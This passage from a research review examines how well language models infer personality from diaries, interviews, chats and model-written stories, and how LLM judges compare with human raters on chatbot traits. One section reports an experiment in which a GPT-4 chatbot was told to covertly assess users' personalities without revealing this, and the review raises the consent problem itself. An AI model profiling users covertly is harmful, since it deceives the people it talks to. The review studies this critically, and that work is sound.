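In the journal version, *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four models. The models' scores correlated with self-reports at no more than .27 for a single questionnaire item and .25 for a whole trait. Asking the models to reason step by step before scoring made little difference. They placed too many people in the middle and upper parts of the scale, especially for agreeableness and conscientiousness. As with the Facebook posts, the ratings were much more consistent than accurate. When the researchers repeated the scoring with one model, its trait scores hardly changed (intraclass correlations of .81 to 1.00), and different models agreed at .54 to .76.

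The preparation of the transcripts may have made the task harder, but it was probably not the main problem. Before scoring, the researchers removed punctuation and "stopwords", common words that a standard software list treats as unimportant. That list includes "I", "no" and "not", so "I was not scared" would become "scared". In a later paper, *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 mini, one of the same four models, the transcripts in conversational form with the interviewers' questions included. The correlations still ran only from −.09 for extraversion to .16 for conscientiousness.

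### Chatbots that ask the questions

The diaries and interviews differ in too many ways for a comparison to show what caused the gap. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) ran a more informative experiment, randomly assigning 566 American adults to different kinds of conversation with a GPT-4 chatbot. Each person exchanged 15 messages with the chatbot, then completed a 60-item Big Five questionnaire.

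The researchers gave the chatbot one of three instructions: to hold a natural conversation while collecting what it needed to rate the user's Big Five traits, to get to know the user as if they had just met, or only to be a helpful assistant. GPT-4 then scored each transcript three times, and the researchers averaged the scores.

The average correlation with self-report was .443 when the chatbot was assessing personality, .218 when it was getting to know the user and .117 when it was a plain assistant. The researchers told half the participants to have a natural conversation and the other half to use the chatbot however they liked, but this made no significant difference. GPT-4 tended to score people lower than they scored themselves, the opposite of the main error in the interviews.

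The assessing chatbot had an advantage because it could ask people about their traits directly. If a chatbot asks whether someone prefers a party or an evening at home, the answer is already a small self-report, and the same person answers similar questions in the questionnaire a few minutes later. Some of the .443 therefore reflects how consistently people describe themselves. That is fine for a conversational replacement for a questionnaire, but it reveals little about how well a judge can read personality from text about other things. The assistant condition is closer to that task.

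The experiment also raises a question of consent. Participants knew they were talking to an AI but not why, and the assessing chatbot had instructions not to reveal that it was evaluating them. They found these conversations as natural and pleasant as those with the chatbot that was only getting to know them. A company could therefore collect this information without users noticing anything odd.

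*Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026), a much smaller study, supports the same conclusion. In it, 33 people each held 20 short chats with Gemini 2.5 Flash, four for each trait. For extraversion, one question was whether the person would rather be alone or call a friend after an exhausting day. A model then scored each person's 20 transcripts together. The scores' correlations with a 50-item questionnaire ranged from .38 for agreeableness to .58 for extraversion. With so few people, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, about .04 to .64 for agreeableness and .30 to .77 for extraversion.

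Matšenas and colleagues describe the chat and questionnaire methods as statistically equivalent for three of the five traits because their average scores did not differ significantly. With 33 participants, the study would miss many real differences, as they acknowledge for conscientiousness. Participants rated the chat-based and questionnaire profiles equally accurate, at about 4 out of 5. These ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, because people readily accept flattering or general descriptions of themselves.

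### Prompted models and trained models

All of these judges worked from instructions alone. Researchers can instead fine-tune a model by continuing its training on examples that include the right answers. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Chawota, Speer and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of scoring a large set of open-ended answers. Zero-shot scores had the worst measurement properties and fine-tuned scores the best, although every method showed some validity. Models trained to predict direct evaluations of the answers, instead of the writers' self-reports, did very well, with an average correlation of .83. Predicting these evaluations is closer to perception than to recognition, since everything they depend on is in the text.

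The gain was much larger on the Kent State interviews. In the later paper, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on 80% of the interviewees and tested it on the rest, about 104 people. In two training runs, its correlations were .69 and .72 for conscientiousness, .63 both times for agreeableness, and about .4 for neuroticism. The correlations for extraversion were .39 and .17, and those for openness were slightly below zero in both runs.

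The results for conscientiousness and agreeableness are surprisingly high. The two conscientiousness items had an estimated reliability of .69, so even a perfect judge of the underlying trait would correlate with them at only about .83. Correcting the observed correlation of .72 for this measurement error gives about .86, roughly twice the usual agreement between people and those who know them well about their personality.

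Lower correlations in an earlier paper by the same group give a reason for doubt. In *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method on the same 518 interviews. They converted each transcript into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and fitted a regression to predict the trait scores. Every correlation was below .26. The later paper used the same embedding program and the same kind of regression, but reports .48 for conscientiousness and .45 for agreeableness. The difference probably comes from how the researchers prepared the transcripts or which people were in the test group. They acknowledge that relying on a single split into training and test groups makes the estimates less certain.

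The mixture of groups could also inflate the trained models' results. Firefighters talked about firefighting, so a model could easily learn which group a speaker belonged to. If the groups differed in average conscientiousness, a model could produce a correlation just by recognising the group. Across the whole sample, self-ratings averaged 2.74 for conscientiousness and 2.63 for agreeableness on a scale from 1 to 5. People usually rate themselves above the midpoint on both, so some groups may have scored far from the others.

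The regression did no better with 414 training interviews than with 82. This also fits the explanation, because a regression that had learned something simple might not need more interviews. The researchers suggest that an untuned setting in the regression may partly explain the lack of improvement. Calculating the correlations separately within each of the five groups would help show whether the models had learned about personality or group membership.

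### Why the results differ

The table compares the prompted judges. The diary figures concern psychological problems and the others the Big Five.

| Text and judge | Text from each person | Length of self-report | Correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diaries, average of six models (Ringwald and colleagues) | About 1,800 words over 15 days | 81 items a day | .32 to .61 |
| Interviews, GPT-5 mini (Zhu and colleagues) | About 3,000 words in one session | 10 items | −.09 to .16 |
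| Chat with an assessing bot, GPT-4 (Peters and colleagues) | 15 messages | 60 items | .25 to .64 |
| Chat with a plain assistant, GPT-4 (Peters and colleagues) | 15 messages | 60 items | 0 to .21 |
| 20 guided chats, Gemini 2.5 Flash (Matšenas and colleagues) | Up to 10 messages per chat | 50 items | .38 to .58 |

The interviewees produced more text than the diarists, so the amount of text does not explain the gap between the diaries and the interviews. Length does matter when there is very little text. When the Kent State group gave a model only the first 100 words of each interview, most correlations were below .06. With 1,000 words, the best were about .22, and the full transcript did not improve on that. The diaries may have worked better because they covered many days and so showed each person in different circumstances. Researchers could test this by scoring the same number of words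 from one day and from many days.

Short questionnaires lower the correlations, but not enough to explain the interview results. Adjusting GPT-5 mini's .16 for the unreliability of the two conscientiousness items raises it only to .19, and a correlation near zero stays near zero after adjustment. Hussain, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Language-based personality assessment from life narratives*, trained models on better data for this purpose. They used life stories of about 2,500 words from some 1,400 older adults who had completed a 240-item questionnaire. Running prompted judges on the same stories would show how much of the weakness in the Kent State results comes from the short questionnaire.

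Predicting questionnaire answers, as Wright and colleagues did, does not seem essential either. GPT-4 scored the chats by trait, and Ringwald and colleagues also asked for one rating per type of problem. The Kent State group tried both methods on its interviews and got weak results from each. Its test was somewhat unfair to the questionnaire method, because it compared predicted and actual answers one at a time, and single answers contain more random error than averages.

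The best-supported explanation is that some questions invite people to reveal their traits more than others do. The chatbot experiment provides the most direct evidence, since the people, the scoring model and the questionnaire were comparable across conditions and only the conversation changed. Chawota and colleagues found that with written answers, too, questions designed to bring out a particular trait worked better than general ones, because the answers contained more information relevant to that trait.

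Zhu and colleagues suggest that their interviews gave weaker results than Wright and colleagues' recordings because the interviews were more structured. But the assessing chatbot also steered people, and it did better than the chatbots that did not. Whether structure helps probably depends on what the questions are about. If an interviewer asks firefighters about a frightening incident, almost all of them will talk about fear, which does little to separate anxious people from calm ones. People who can choose which event of the day to describe reveal something about themselves by what they pick.

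Researchers who score transcripts collected for another purpose, such as customer service calls, should therefore expect results closer to the plain assistant's .117 than to the assessing chatbot's .443.

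## Recovering an assigned personality from text that a model wrote

Researchers can assign personality traits to a language model in its prompt, then check whether another model recovers them from the first model's text. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, set traits at nine levels using 104 adjectives and reported that the assigned traits carried over into social media posts the models wrote. Later work uses richer descriptions and longer texts.

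High recovery is hard to interpret because the model that writes the text and the model that scores it may have learned the same clichés about each trait.

### From a questionnaire to a life story and back

*Stories of Your Life as Others* (Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic, 2026) reports the most elaborate test. It starts with 290 real people from PARSEL, a dataset of short recorded conversations between people choosing partners for joint tasks. Each had completed a 60-item HEXACO questionnaire and scales for trust, social anxiety and psychopathic traits, which together gave 15 scores.

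In the first step, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a description of each person, about 1,000 words long, addressed to "you" and full of examples of behaviour. Its input was the person's scores, their individual HEXACO answers, biographical facts from their conversations, and a short note on their appearance.

In the second step, another model read the description and played that person in a life story interview. The psychologist Dan McAdams designed this format, which asks about the chapters of a life, its key scenes and the future. Each interview had 24 answers and was about 8,000 words long. GPT-4.1 was the main writer. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and Mercury 2 also wrote life stories for all 290 people, and six more models wrote them for 154.

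In the third step, a scorer read the story without seeing the profile or the description and rated the narrator on all 60 HEXACO items. The researchers averaged the item ratings into six trait scores and correlated these with the participant's own scores. The three scorers were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash.

With GPT-4.1 as writer and Sonnet as scorer, the correlations averaged .750 and ranged from .682 for conscientiousness to .825 for extraversion. The nine scores from the other scales had lower correlations, from .31 to .65. Correlations for prompted judges have mostly stayed below .45 on real people's posts and speech, but Wigler and colleagues caution against a direct comparison. The stories were written to express a profile, whereas personality is only one of many influences on what real people write.

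### What the 85% figure compares

The researchers report that .750 is 85% of the human ceiling of .887, which is the median correlation when 416 people in another study completed a HEXACO questionnaire twice, 13 days apart. The comparison is odd because retesting measures how consistently people answer the same questions, and nobody in the life story study answered them again. The participants' answers went into the first step, and the scorer filled in the same 60 items at the end, so .750 measures how well a known set of answers could be recovered after two rewritings.

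When Sonnet scored the 1,000-word descriptions instead of the stories, the average correlation was .882, so turning a description into a story lowered the correlation by about .13, to .750. The ratio of .750 to .882 also happens to be 85%, but it measures how faithfully the story conveys a profile and doesn't indicate how well a model could read a real person.

### The pull of the models' default character

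The procedure also shifted everyone's scores on some traits, which the correlations do not show. Wigler and colleagues compared the scores at each step with the participants' questionnaires to find where these errors arose.

The descriptions already made people sound better than they had rated themselves, by 0.50 points for honesty-humility and 0.20 for conscientiousness on a scale from 1 to 5. For the later steps, the researchers also tested the models with no assigned personality. GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 5.0 for honesty-humility and 1.0 to 1.3 for emotionality on the questionnaire, where people average 3.43 and 3.29. Sonnet's scores for life stories that the same models told without a profile were less extreme, at 4.4 to 4.8 for honesty-humility and roughly 2.2 to 2.8 for emotionality. The researchers attribute this default character to training that makes chatbots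 helpful, honest and harmless.

An assigned profile has to counteract the model's default personality. For honesty-humility in GPT-4.1's stories, the researchers estimated that the default raised scores by 1.78 points and the profile lowered them by 1.41, leaving them 0.37 too high. Adding the half point from the descriptions brings the total error to nearly 0.9 points, enough to make an average participant look unusually honest. The estimated effect of the default depends on the baseline, since the models scored higher on the questionnaire than in their stories, but the remaining error does not.

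Two scorers produced almost the same pattern of errors (r = .994). Wigler and colleagues conclude that the distortion comes from what the models learned in common, not from one scorer's quirks. But both scorers read the same stories, so the stories themselves may have sounded too honest, or both scorers may have been lenient. The study had no human readers, who could have helped separate these explanations.

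### One stereotype on both sides

Recovering an assigned personality from model-written text can be circular. If language models write every conscientious character as someone who colour-codes a diary, and also treat a colour-coded diary as a sign of conscientiousness, a model scoring the text would recover the assigned trait almost perfectly. A human reader might still find the character a caricature, or see an anxious person instead of an organised one.

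When Wigler and colleagues excluded cases where a model scored its own stories, the results for the three main writers stayed between .72 and .75 whichever company's model did the scoring. This counts against the simplest version of the objection, that a model recognises its own habits. GPT-5.4 scored GPT-4.1's stories no more accurately than Sonnet did, although OpenAI made both GPT models. Sonnet was the best scorer but one of the two weakest writers, with an average of about .65. OLMo, an open model whose training data did not contain PARSEL, reached .611 as a scorer, so recovery does not depend on having seen the participants' data.

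Wigler and colleagues acknowledge that different companies' models learn from much the same English text on the web. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 recovered traits at just under .70 from stories by Mercury 2, a diffusion model, which refines a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it word by word. The researchers take this as a sign that the link between personality and language comes from the training data. That is plausible, but the result would be the same if the models had all picked up the same clichés from that data.

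### Real profiles and texts without trait words

Real people's profiles make the test harder than lists of adjectives do, because many people score near the middle on several traits, and a scorer has to detect moderate differences and unusual combinations. But the profiles make only the input realistic. No participant told their own life story, so nobody could compare the invented stories with real ones.

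The researchers partially checked this with 248 participants who had at least three recorded conversations. Language models rated ten features, such as warmth, vulnerability and humour, in the stories and in the conversations. Correlations between a person's invented story and real conversations ranged from .08 to .27. The researchers count nine of the ten as significant, but only five have published p-values below .005, the stricter threshold they set because they ran ten tests. Even these five correlations may arise partly because the descriptions included facts taken from the same conversations.

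A scorer could also succeed by recognizing the questionnaire's wording in a story. Wigler and colleagues compared every sentence in about 2.3 million words of stories with the questionnaire's 60 items, and none came close to copying one. They measured the share of words that two sentences have in common, which misses paraphrases. For example, "Small things keep me up at night" would not count as a copy of "I often worry about details", though it gives a scorer the same answer. Each story contained about eight self-descriptions that overlapped with the questionnaire in theme.

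In a stronger control, Gemini removed the biographical details from the descriptions, and models then had to pick the description that matched each story from a set of five. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast were right 79% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The stories therefore carry information about personality itself, at least when language models read them.

### How well human readers agree

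In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality*, Molchanova, Mikhailova and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x22B and Claude 3 Haiku answer questions about their preferences and outlook while expressing one trait at a level from 1 to 5. Eight human annotators, three to a text, scored 288 of the answers from −2 (low) to +2 (high) and highlighted the words that had influenced them.

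The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. Kappa ranged from .59 for neuroticism to .71 for agreeableness when raters judged whether a text showed the trait at all, and from .57 to .70 when they judged whether the level was low, middle, high or impossible to tell. This is good agreement for personality ratings, although some of it may come from the prompts, since about 16% of the wording patterns the researchers found came from the instructions to the models.

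Readers agreed much less in *PersonaLLM* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an early study of the same question. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 five adjectives each, one for each Big Five trait, such as "introverted" or "conscientious", and told them to write 800-word personal stories without mentioning their traits. About 97% of GPT-3.5's stories and 32% of GPT-4's mentioned them anyway. The researchers therefore chose 32 GPT-4 stories without explicit trait words, one for each combination of high and low traits, and had five people rate each story from 1 to 5.

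Krippendorff's alpha among these raters lay between −.03 and .11, close to no agreement beyond chance. Individual raters identified the assigned extraversion 68% of the time and agreeableness 51%, and did about as poorly on the other three traits. A majority vote of the five raised accuracy to 84% for extraversion and 69% for agreeableness. Jiang and colleagues treat 50% as chance, but a rating of 3 counted as neutral. If neutral answers were also counted as wrong, as their description suggests, someone choosing ratings at random would be right 40% of the time. The raters therefore probably did a little better than guessing.

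The two sets of texts differ in how much of the assigned personality shows in them. Molchanova and colleagues' models expressed one trait at a time when answering a question about themselves, while each GPT-4 story mixed five traits into a plot. The raters also differed, and Molchanova and colleagues gave theirs detailed instructions. As in interviews and chats with people, the question affects how much of a trait shows.

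### How well judges match human readers

Molchanova and colleagues had GPT-4o score the same texts under the annotators' instructions, listing clues before it decided. Measured against the annotators' majority, its F1 for whether a trait was present ranged from .87 for openness to .63 for neuroticism, and its F1 for the trait's level ranged from .78 to .50. Its neuroticism scores differed from the annotators' mean score by an average of 1.77 points on a scale from −2 to 2, where always answering 0 would never be off by more than 2 points.

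This weakness affects one of the paper's main findings. The researchers report that most models wrote text low in neuroticism even when told to make it high, and that nearly half of the neuroticism texts showed no detectable sign of the trait. Both results come from GPT-4o's scores, so the models may have failed to express neuroticism, or GPT-4o may have failed to detect it. GPT-4o was also one of the four models that wrote the texts.

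GPT-4 also both wrote and judged stories in PersonaLLM. It judged extraversion correctly in 97% of the stories, compared with 84% for the five people combined. It may be a better reader than a small crowd, or it may have recognised its own way of writing an extravert. Its average ratings also differed from people's. Half the narrators had each trait set high and half low, so an unbiased reader's ratings should average about 3.

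| Trait | Human average | GPT-4 average |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 3.22 | 3.00 |
| Agreeableness | 3.42 | 4.01 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.86 | 4.04 |
| Neuroticism | 2.76 | 2.02 |
| Openness | 3.54 | 4.03 |

People also rated the narrators as more conscientious and less neurotic than the researchers had asked for, so part of the shift is in the stories themselves. GPT-4's ratings were further towards the desirable end than people's on every trait except extraversion, and it rated the narrators as much calmer than people did.

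Model judges seem to do better in other comparisons, mostly on easier material. In *PERSONA* (2026), two model judges scored text whose traits the researchers had strengthened or weakened by changing the writing model's internal activity. On all ten traits, their scores correlated above .87 with the average of three human experts, who did not know how strongly the researchers had adjusted each text. Such adjustments can produce texts that range from one extreme of a trait to the other, which raises the correlation, as does averaging three experts. Contreras found correlations of only .14 to .60 on single replies from models answering in their default manner.

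*Persistent Personas* (2025) compared a judge with one human, a member of the research team, on 50 Big Five ratings of models playing assigned characters. The two gave the same score 62% of the time and scores within one point 88% of the time. This comparison cannot show how outside readers would rate the text.

### When the task hides the trait

A judge can also miss an assigned trait that human readers detect. *Large Language Model Agent Personality and Response Appropriateness* (Jayakumar, Dash and Mukherjee, 2025) tested two poetry experts built on GPT-4o mini, one introverted and one extraverted, with 94 questions about Matthew Arnold's poem "Dover Beach". Gemini labelled each answer "introvert" or "extrovert" and chose "introvert" more often for both experts, even though the extraverted one wrote longer answers and used emojis. Its most common reason was that the answer gave a detailed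 explanation, as any expert's answer would.

A smaller classifier trained on Reddit comments made the same mistake and even rated the extraverted expert as less extraverted than the introverted one. Its training data contained 7,134 introverts and 1,920 extraverts. Jayakumar and colleagues suspect a similar bias in Gemini, whose training data they cannot inspect.

The evidence from human judges is limited. The researchers say that linguists found the correct personality evident in most conversations, but they call the assessment preliminary and give no counts. They print four answers with the linguists' comments, and the linguists found no personality marker in two of them. Both prompts also told the model to be "friendly" and conversational, which confounded the test. That may explain why Gemini described the introverted expert as friendly more often than the extraverted one, a result the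 researchers call an anomaly.

The expert role probably matters more than any bias towards introversion. Nagao and colleagues found that when a model played a salesperson, its overall profile was similar whichever trait they assigned, except neuroticism. If a judge rarely recovers the traits assigned to a chatbot with a job, the reason may therefore be that the job keeps the trait from showing much in the text. Human readers are needed to tell this apart from a mistake by the judge.

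### Telling readers that the author is a model

Jiang and colleagues told half of their raters that an AI had written the stories. Those raters' extraversion scores correlated at .42 with the scores from the personality questionnaire that each GPT-4 character had filled in, compared with .64 for the other raters. Correlations for the other traits were already low and changed little. Agreeableness went from .33 to .32 and conscientiousness from .26 to .20, and openness was no longer significant. An earlier version of the paper reports that accuracy fell by more than 10% for some traits. With 32 stories, only the drop for extraversion looks large enough to take seriously.

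The researchers do not know why this happened. Raters who knew that an AI wrote the stories also found them less personal (3.99 against 4.32 out of 5), so some may have been reluctant to attribute a personality to a program. GPT-4's average extraversion rating was 3.00 in both conditions. Chatbot users normally know that they are talking to a program, so a judge meant to predict their impressions needs to be checked against raters who also know that a program wrote the text.

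### Whether people share the models' stereotypes

If people share the models' stereotypes, a judge that relies on those stereotypes will still predict how readers see a text. Psychologists use the term implicit personality theory for a person's assumptions about which traits go together, such as that warm people are also honest. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model has similar assumptions.

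The researchers compared how closely traits are related in human ratings and in a language model. The human data were 77.4 million ratings of fictional characters by volunteers, in which two traits count as close if the characters who score high on one also score high on the other. For the model, the researchers had Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct play characters at opposite ends of each trait and recorded the difference in its internal activity. Two traits count as close if these differences point in a similar direction. Across 385 traits, the two sets of relationships correlated at .77. The prompts named characters whom the volunteers had rated as extreme examples, which may have helped. On 220 traits where the researchers could compare prompts with and without the names, the correlation was .78 with them and .64 without.

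The model therefore groups traits largely as people do. Geng and colleagues also asked people which end of a trait each of 100 model-written texts expressed. The annotators agreed with one another on 76% of the texts, and the model judge agreed with them on 73%. This makes it less likely that model judges and human readers identify entirely different traits, at least when a text is written to express one end of a scale.

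The volunteers' ratings reflect impressions of fictional characters, whose personalities authors often make easy to recognise. A model that has learned these stereotypes could write a convincing extravert and recognise one, yet still score real extraverts poorly. So high recovery from model-written stories is compatible with the weak correlations for real posts and interviews.

### Signs of caricature

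Exaggeration is the part of the objection that researchers have tested least. Recovery is measured as a correlation, so it can stay high even when a writer doubles the strength of every trait. Jiang and colleagues' raters complained of exaggeration in some stories, and one thought that the narrator had changed character partway through. Four of the ten story extracts in their paper use the word "sanctuary", each time for a quiet place where the narrator is alone. That word could help a scorer recognize GPT-4's introverts but would be almost no help in recognizing real ones.

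Word counts show the same tendency. Jiang and colleagues compared the stories with the student essays and looked for word categories associated with each trait in both. GPT-4 shared 17 of 36 patterns with the students for openness and 11 of 31 for conscientiousness. Narrators told to be conscientious used more words about achievement, as the stereotype suggests, but conscientious students did not. The stories and the essays answered different prompts, so some of the mismatch may be unrelated to personality.

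Wigler and colleagues' stories also reflected personality more in content than in style. Emotionality correlated at .74 with how vulnerable the narrator sounded, while sentence length and paragraph structure had almost no relation to any trait. Sentence length also barely varied between participants' stories, although it varied a great deal in the real conversations. Models seem to express personality through what a character says happened and how it felt, and to leave out most differences in style.

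Moderate traits are also hard to recover. When Molchanova and colleagues asked for a middle level of a trait, the judge often labelled the text as high or low, and they conclude that most models struggle with subtle differences. Recovery was still high in the life stories, although many of the profiles were moderate, perhaps because a 1,000-word description conveys "moderately" better than a number does.

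A direct test of caricature would compare stories that people told about themselves with stories that models wrote from the same people's questionnaire scores. Readers would rate both without knowing which were which. The PARSEL participants never recorded their life stories, but the older adults in the study by Hussain and colleagues did, so the human stories for such a test already exist.

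## Human raters and model judges rate the same 25 models

In the tests with assigned personalities, one model wrote to express a trait and another looked for it. Contreras instead studied chatbots answering everyday questions with no assigned character. People and model judges rated the replies on the same statements. Each model also filled in a questionnaire about itself, so he could check whether the judges agreed more closely with the human raters or with the models' self-descriptions.

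### Traits based on how models behave

Contreras did not use the Big Five, which may not describe models at all. In *Personality Without Persons* (2026), Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues found that differences between 244 models made up only 3% of the variation in their Big Five scores. The same researchers argue in *LLMs Aren't Human* (2026) that models' answers to personality tests do not fully meet any of the six criteria that define personality in people.

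Contreras started with twelve tendencies researchers had already described in chatbots, such as agreeing too readily with users, refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested detail, and wrote 240 statements about them. Each of the 25 models, which came from 17 developers, rated its agreement with every statement 30 times on a scale from 1 to 5. Contreras then used factor analysis to sort the statements into groups. The statistical rule he had planned for choosing the number of groups produced some that were too small to interpret, so he settled on five. He kept 100 of the statements and read them before naming the groups.

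The test of the models' behavior used 20 prompts, four aimed at each trait. Each model answered every prompt five times, for a total of 2,500 replies. Raters scored each reply on all five traits, not only the one the prompt was aimed at.

| Trait | What a high score means | Example of a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | The reply addresses the user's own situation and is not generic | A parent has found unfamiliar pills in a teenager's backpack |
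| Deference | The reply defers to the user and does not offer its own judgment | Someone plans to boil an expensive steak for 20 minutes |
| Boldness | The reply takes an original approach | Someone wants a Mother's Day card for a mother who loves gardening and old films |
| Guardedness | The reply holds back from fully engaging with the request | A novelist wants a realistic scene about getting a fake driving licence |
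| Verbosity | The reply gives more information than the user asked for | Someone asks when the Roman Empire fell |

### The raters

Contreras recruited 151 people through Prolific, a website where people do research tasks for pay. Each person practised on two replies, with feedback comparing their scores with reference scores, and then rated six replies from the study and one quality-check reply. This produced 906 ratings of 300 replies, about three per reply.

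The judges, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, together rated all 2,500 replies. Their instructions contained the same five statements, four scored examples and a reminder to rate how the AI communicates, regardless of whether its answer is correct. For both people and judges, each statement appeared at random in one of two opposite versions, such as "held back" or "fully engaged". Contreras reversed the scores for the second version so that a rater who tends to agree with every statement would not push all the scores up.

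No judge rated replies from its own company's models, so no judge could favor its own text. Ten of the 25 models came from the judges' companies, so only two of the three judges rated those models' replies.

### Agreement on single replies and on whole models

The table orders the traits by how well people and judges agreed about single replies. The first three columns of figures are intraclass correlations and the last two are Pearson correlations. The human and judge figures average over different numbers of raters, so they are easier to compare down a column than across a row.

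| Trait | Among people, single replies | Among judges, single replies | People and judges, single replies | People and judges, model averages, same 300 replies | People and judges, model averages, judges' scores for all 2,500 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | .43 | .82 | .51 | .78 | .63 |
| Verbosity | .42 | .61 | .45 | .53 | .53 |
| Responsiveness | .18 | .49 | .42 | .62 | .59 |
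| Boldness | .25 | .43 | .16 | .57 | .55 |
| Deference | .20 | .31 | .12 | .38 | .25 |

For single replies, the Pearson correlation between human and judge scores ranged from .14 for deference to .60 for guardedness. A judge's deference score for one reply therefore barely predicts how people would score that reply.

Agreement was much higher when Contreras averaged the scores for each model and compared the 25 averages. The correlations in the last column have a mean of .51, with a 95% confidence interval of .28 to .66. Deference is the only trait whose own interval includes zero.

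### Why averaging raises agreement

A score for one reply reflects the model's general tendency, but also the prompt, chance features of that reply and the habits of whoever rated it. The general tendency is the same in every reply by that model. The other influences vary, so they partly cancel out when researchers average many scores. A standard formula, named after Spearman and William Brown, gives the reliability of an average of n scores, where r is the reliability of one:

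reliability of the average = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The human raters saw about 12 replies from each model, and the judges saw 100. If a model's general tendency accounted for only a tenth of the variation in scores for single replies, it would account for 57% of the variation in averages over 12 replies (12 × .1 ÷ (1 + 11 × .1)) and 92% in averages over 100. Two raters who hardly agree about single replies can therefore agree well about models, provided their errors differ from reply to reply.

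Using a judge to flag individual replies as too guarded or too wordy requires agreement on single replies, but agreement on averages is enough to tell which of several models is wordier. Studies that change one model and measure the effect also rely on averages, but two versions of the same model may differ much less than models from 17 developers do. A correlation across 25 quite different models may therefore overstate how well a judge would detect the change.

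### How the choice of replies affects the figures

People rated only 300 of the 2,500 replies. Contreras balanced these by developer, by the trait each prompt targeted and by whether the judges' combined rating fell in the lowest, middle or highest third. This deliberately widened the range of scores, because a purely random sample might have contained few extreme replies.

Correlations are higher when scores are more spread out. For example, if a judge's scores correlate at .40 with human scores in a random sample, choosing replies that make the judge's scores 1.5 times as spread out would raise the correlation to about .55, even though the judge would be no more accurate on any given reply. Contreras warns that agreement figures from these 300 replies apply only to this subset. The figures probably overstate how well the judges would match people in everyday use, where most replies are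 unremarkable.

The subset was also uneven across models. GPT-5.4 received 17 human ratings and Kimi K2.5 received 57. Models received between 2 and 18 ratings for their replies to the four guardedness prompts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had no human ratings for replies to the responsiveness or boldness prompts. A request for a realistic scene about a fake licence invites more caution than a question about crocodiles, so a model's average guardedness depends partly on which of its replies people rated.

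This matters most when the human and judge averages come from the same 300 replies. If most of one model's replies answer sensitive requests, people and judges will both score it as guarded, and their averages will agree for a reason unrelated to the model's character. This may be part of why the correlation for guardedness was .78 on the same replies but .63 when the judges' averages covered all 2,500. The lower figures are therefore a better guide to how well judges rank models.

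### The ceiling set by the human ratings

Human raters disagreed a lot about single replies, so their averages contain noise. To measure that noise, Contreras randomly split each model's ratings in half, correlated the halves across the 25 models and adjusted for the smaller number of ratings in each half. He repeated this 1,000 times. Reliability was .62 for guardedness, .50 for boldness, .47 for responsiveness and .31 for both deference and verbosity.

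By Spearman's formula, the ceiling for a perfect judge is the square root of this reliability, which is about .79 for guardedness, .71 for boldness, .69 for responsiveness, and .56 for verbosity and deference. A perfect judge would have averaged about .66 over the five traits, so the observed mean of .51 is about 77% of the ceiling. The judges reached about 95% of the ceiling on verbosity, between 78% and 86% on guardedness, boldness and responsiveness, and only 45% on deference.

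These percentages are rough because the reliabilities are themselves estimates from 25 models. The reliabilities may also be too high. Contreras split the ratings rather than the replies, so two people's ratings of the same reply could fall into different halves, and the halves agree partly because they cover the same replies. Ratings of a fresh set of replies from each model would probably match the first ratings less well, which would lower the ceiling and make the judges' results look even better.

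People's ratings are so noisy, though, that a judge that detects real differences between the models and a judge with a modest systematic error can produce similar correlations. Collecting more human ratings per model would be the most direct way to tell the two apart.

### Concrete traits are easier to judge

Contreras describes a concreteness gradient, in which agreement is highest for traits that appear directly in the text. Guardedness and verbosity had the highest agreement among people, among judges and between the two groups when they rated single replies. Deference and boldness had the lowest agreement between people and judges.

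Readers can see whether a reply refuses part of a request or adds three unwanted paragraphs, but their judgment of its deference depends on what they think it should have done. If a model tells the user that boiling a good steak will ruin it and then explains how to boil it, one rater may notice the advice against boiling and another may notice that the model complied. Contreras suggests that judges apply different conversational norms when they rate deference. Ratings of people show the same pattern.

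The prompts could instead explain the low correlation for deference. If nearly every model warned against boiling the steak, the replies would hardly differ in deference, which would lower the correlation. Contreras accepts that 20 prompts may have drawn out too little of the behaviour he wanted to measure. The gradient also weakens when he compares whole models. Verbosity drops from second place to fourth, below responsiveness and boldness, although guardedness and deference stay at the two ends.

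A judge still generally needs more human checking on less concrete traits. Most Big Five traits are closer to responsiveness than to verbosity, which is more concrete, because a reader has to interpret what counts as warm, curious or anxious. A judge that matches human ratings of how often a chatbot refuses requests may not match them on agreeableness.

### Word count as a cue

Contreras checked how much the verbosity ratings depended on reply length. Across the 25 models, the judges' average verbosity scores correlated with the average number of words per reply at .87 (95% confidence interval .79 to .96), while the human scores correlated at .44 (.08 to .73). He concludes that the judges' ratings depend almost entirely on length, whereas people give it moderate weight.

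Both groups rated a statement about information beyond what the user asked for, which is not the same as length. A complicated question may need a long answer, and even a short answer to a simple question can end with an unwanted warning. If a company trained a chatbot to use fewer words, a judge that relies on length would rate it as less verbose even if it still added unrequested information to every reply.

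However, the gap between .87 and .44 exaggerates the difference between judges and people. Correcting for the low reliability of people's verbosity ratings raises the human figure from .44 to about .79. With only 25 models, this corrected value is very uncertain, but people may rely on length almost as much as the judges do and apply it less consistently. The judges rated all the replies used in the word counts, while people rated about one in eight, which would also lower the human figure.

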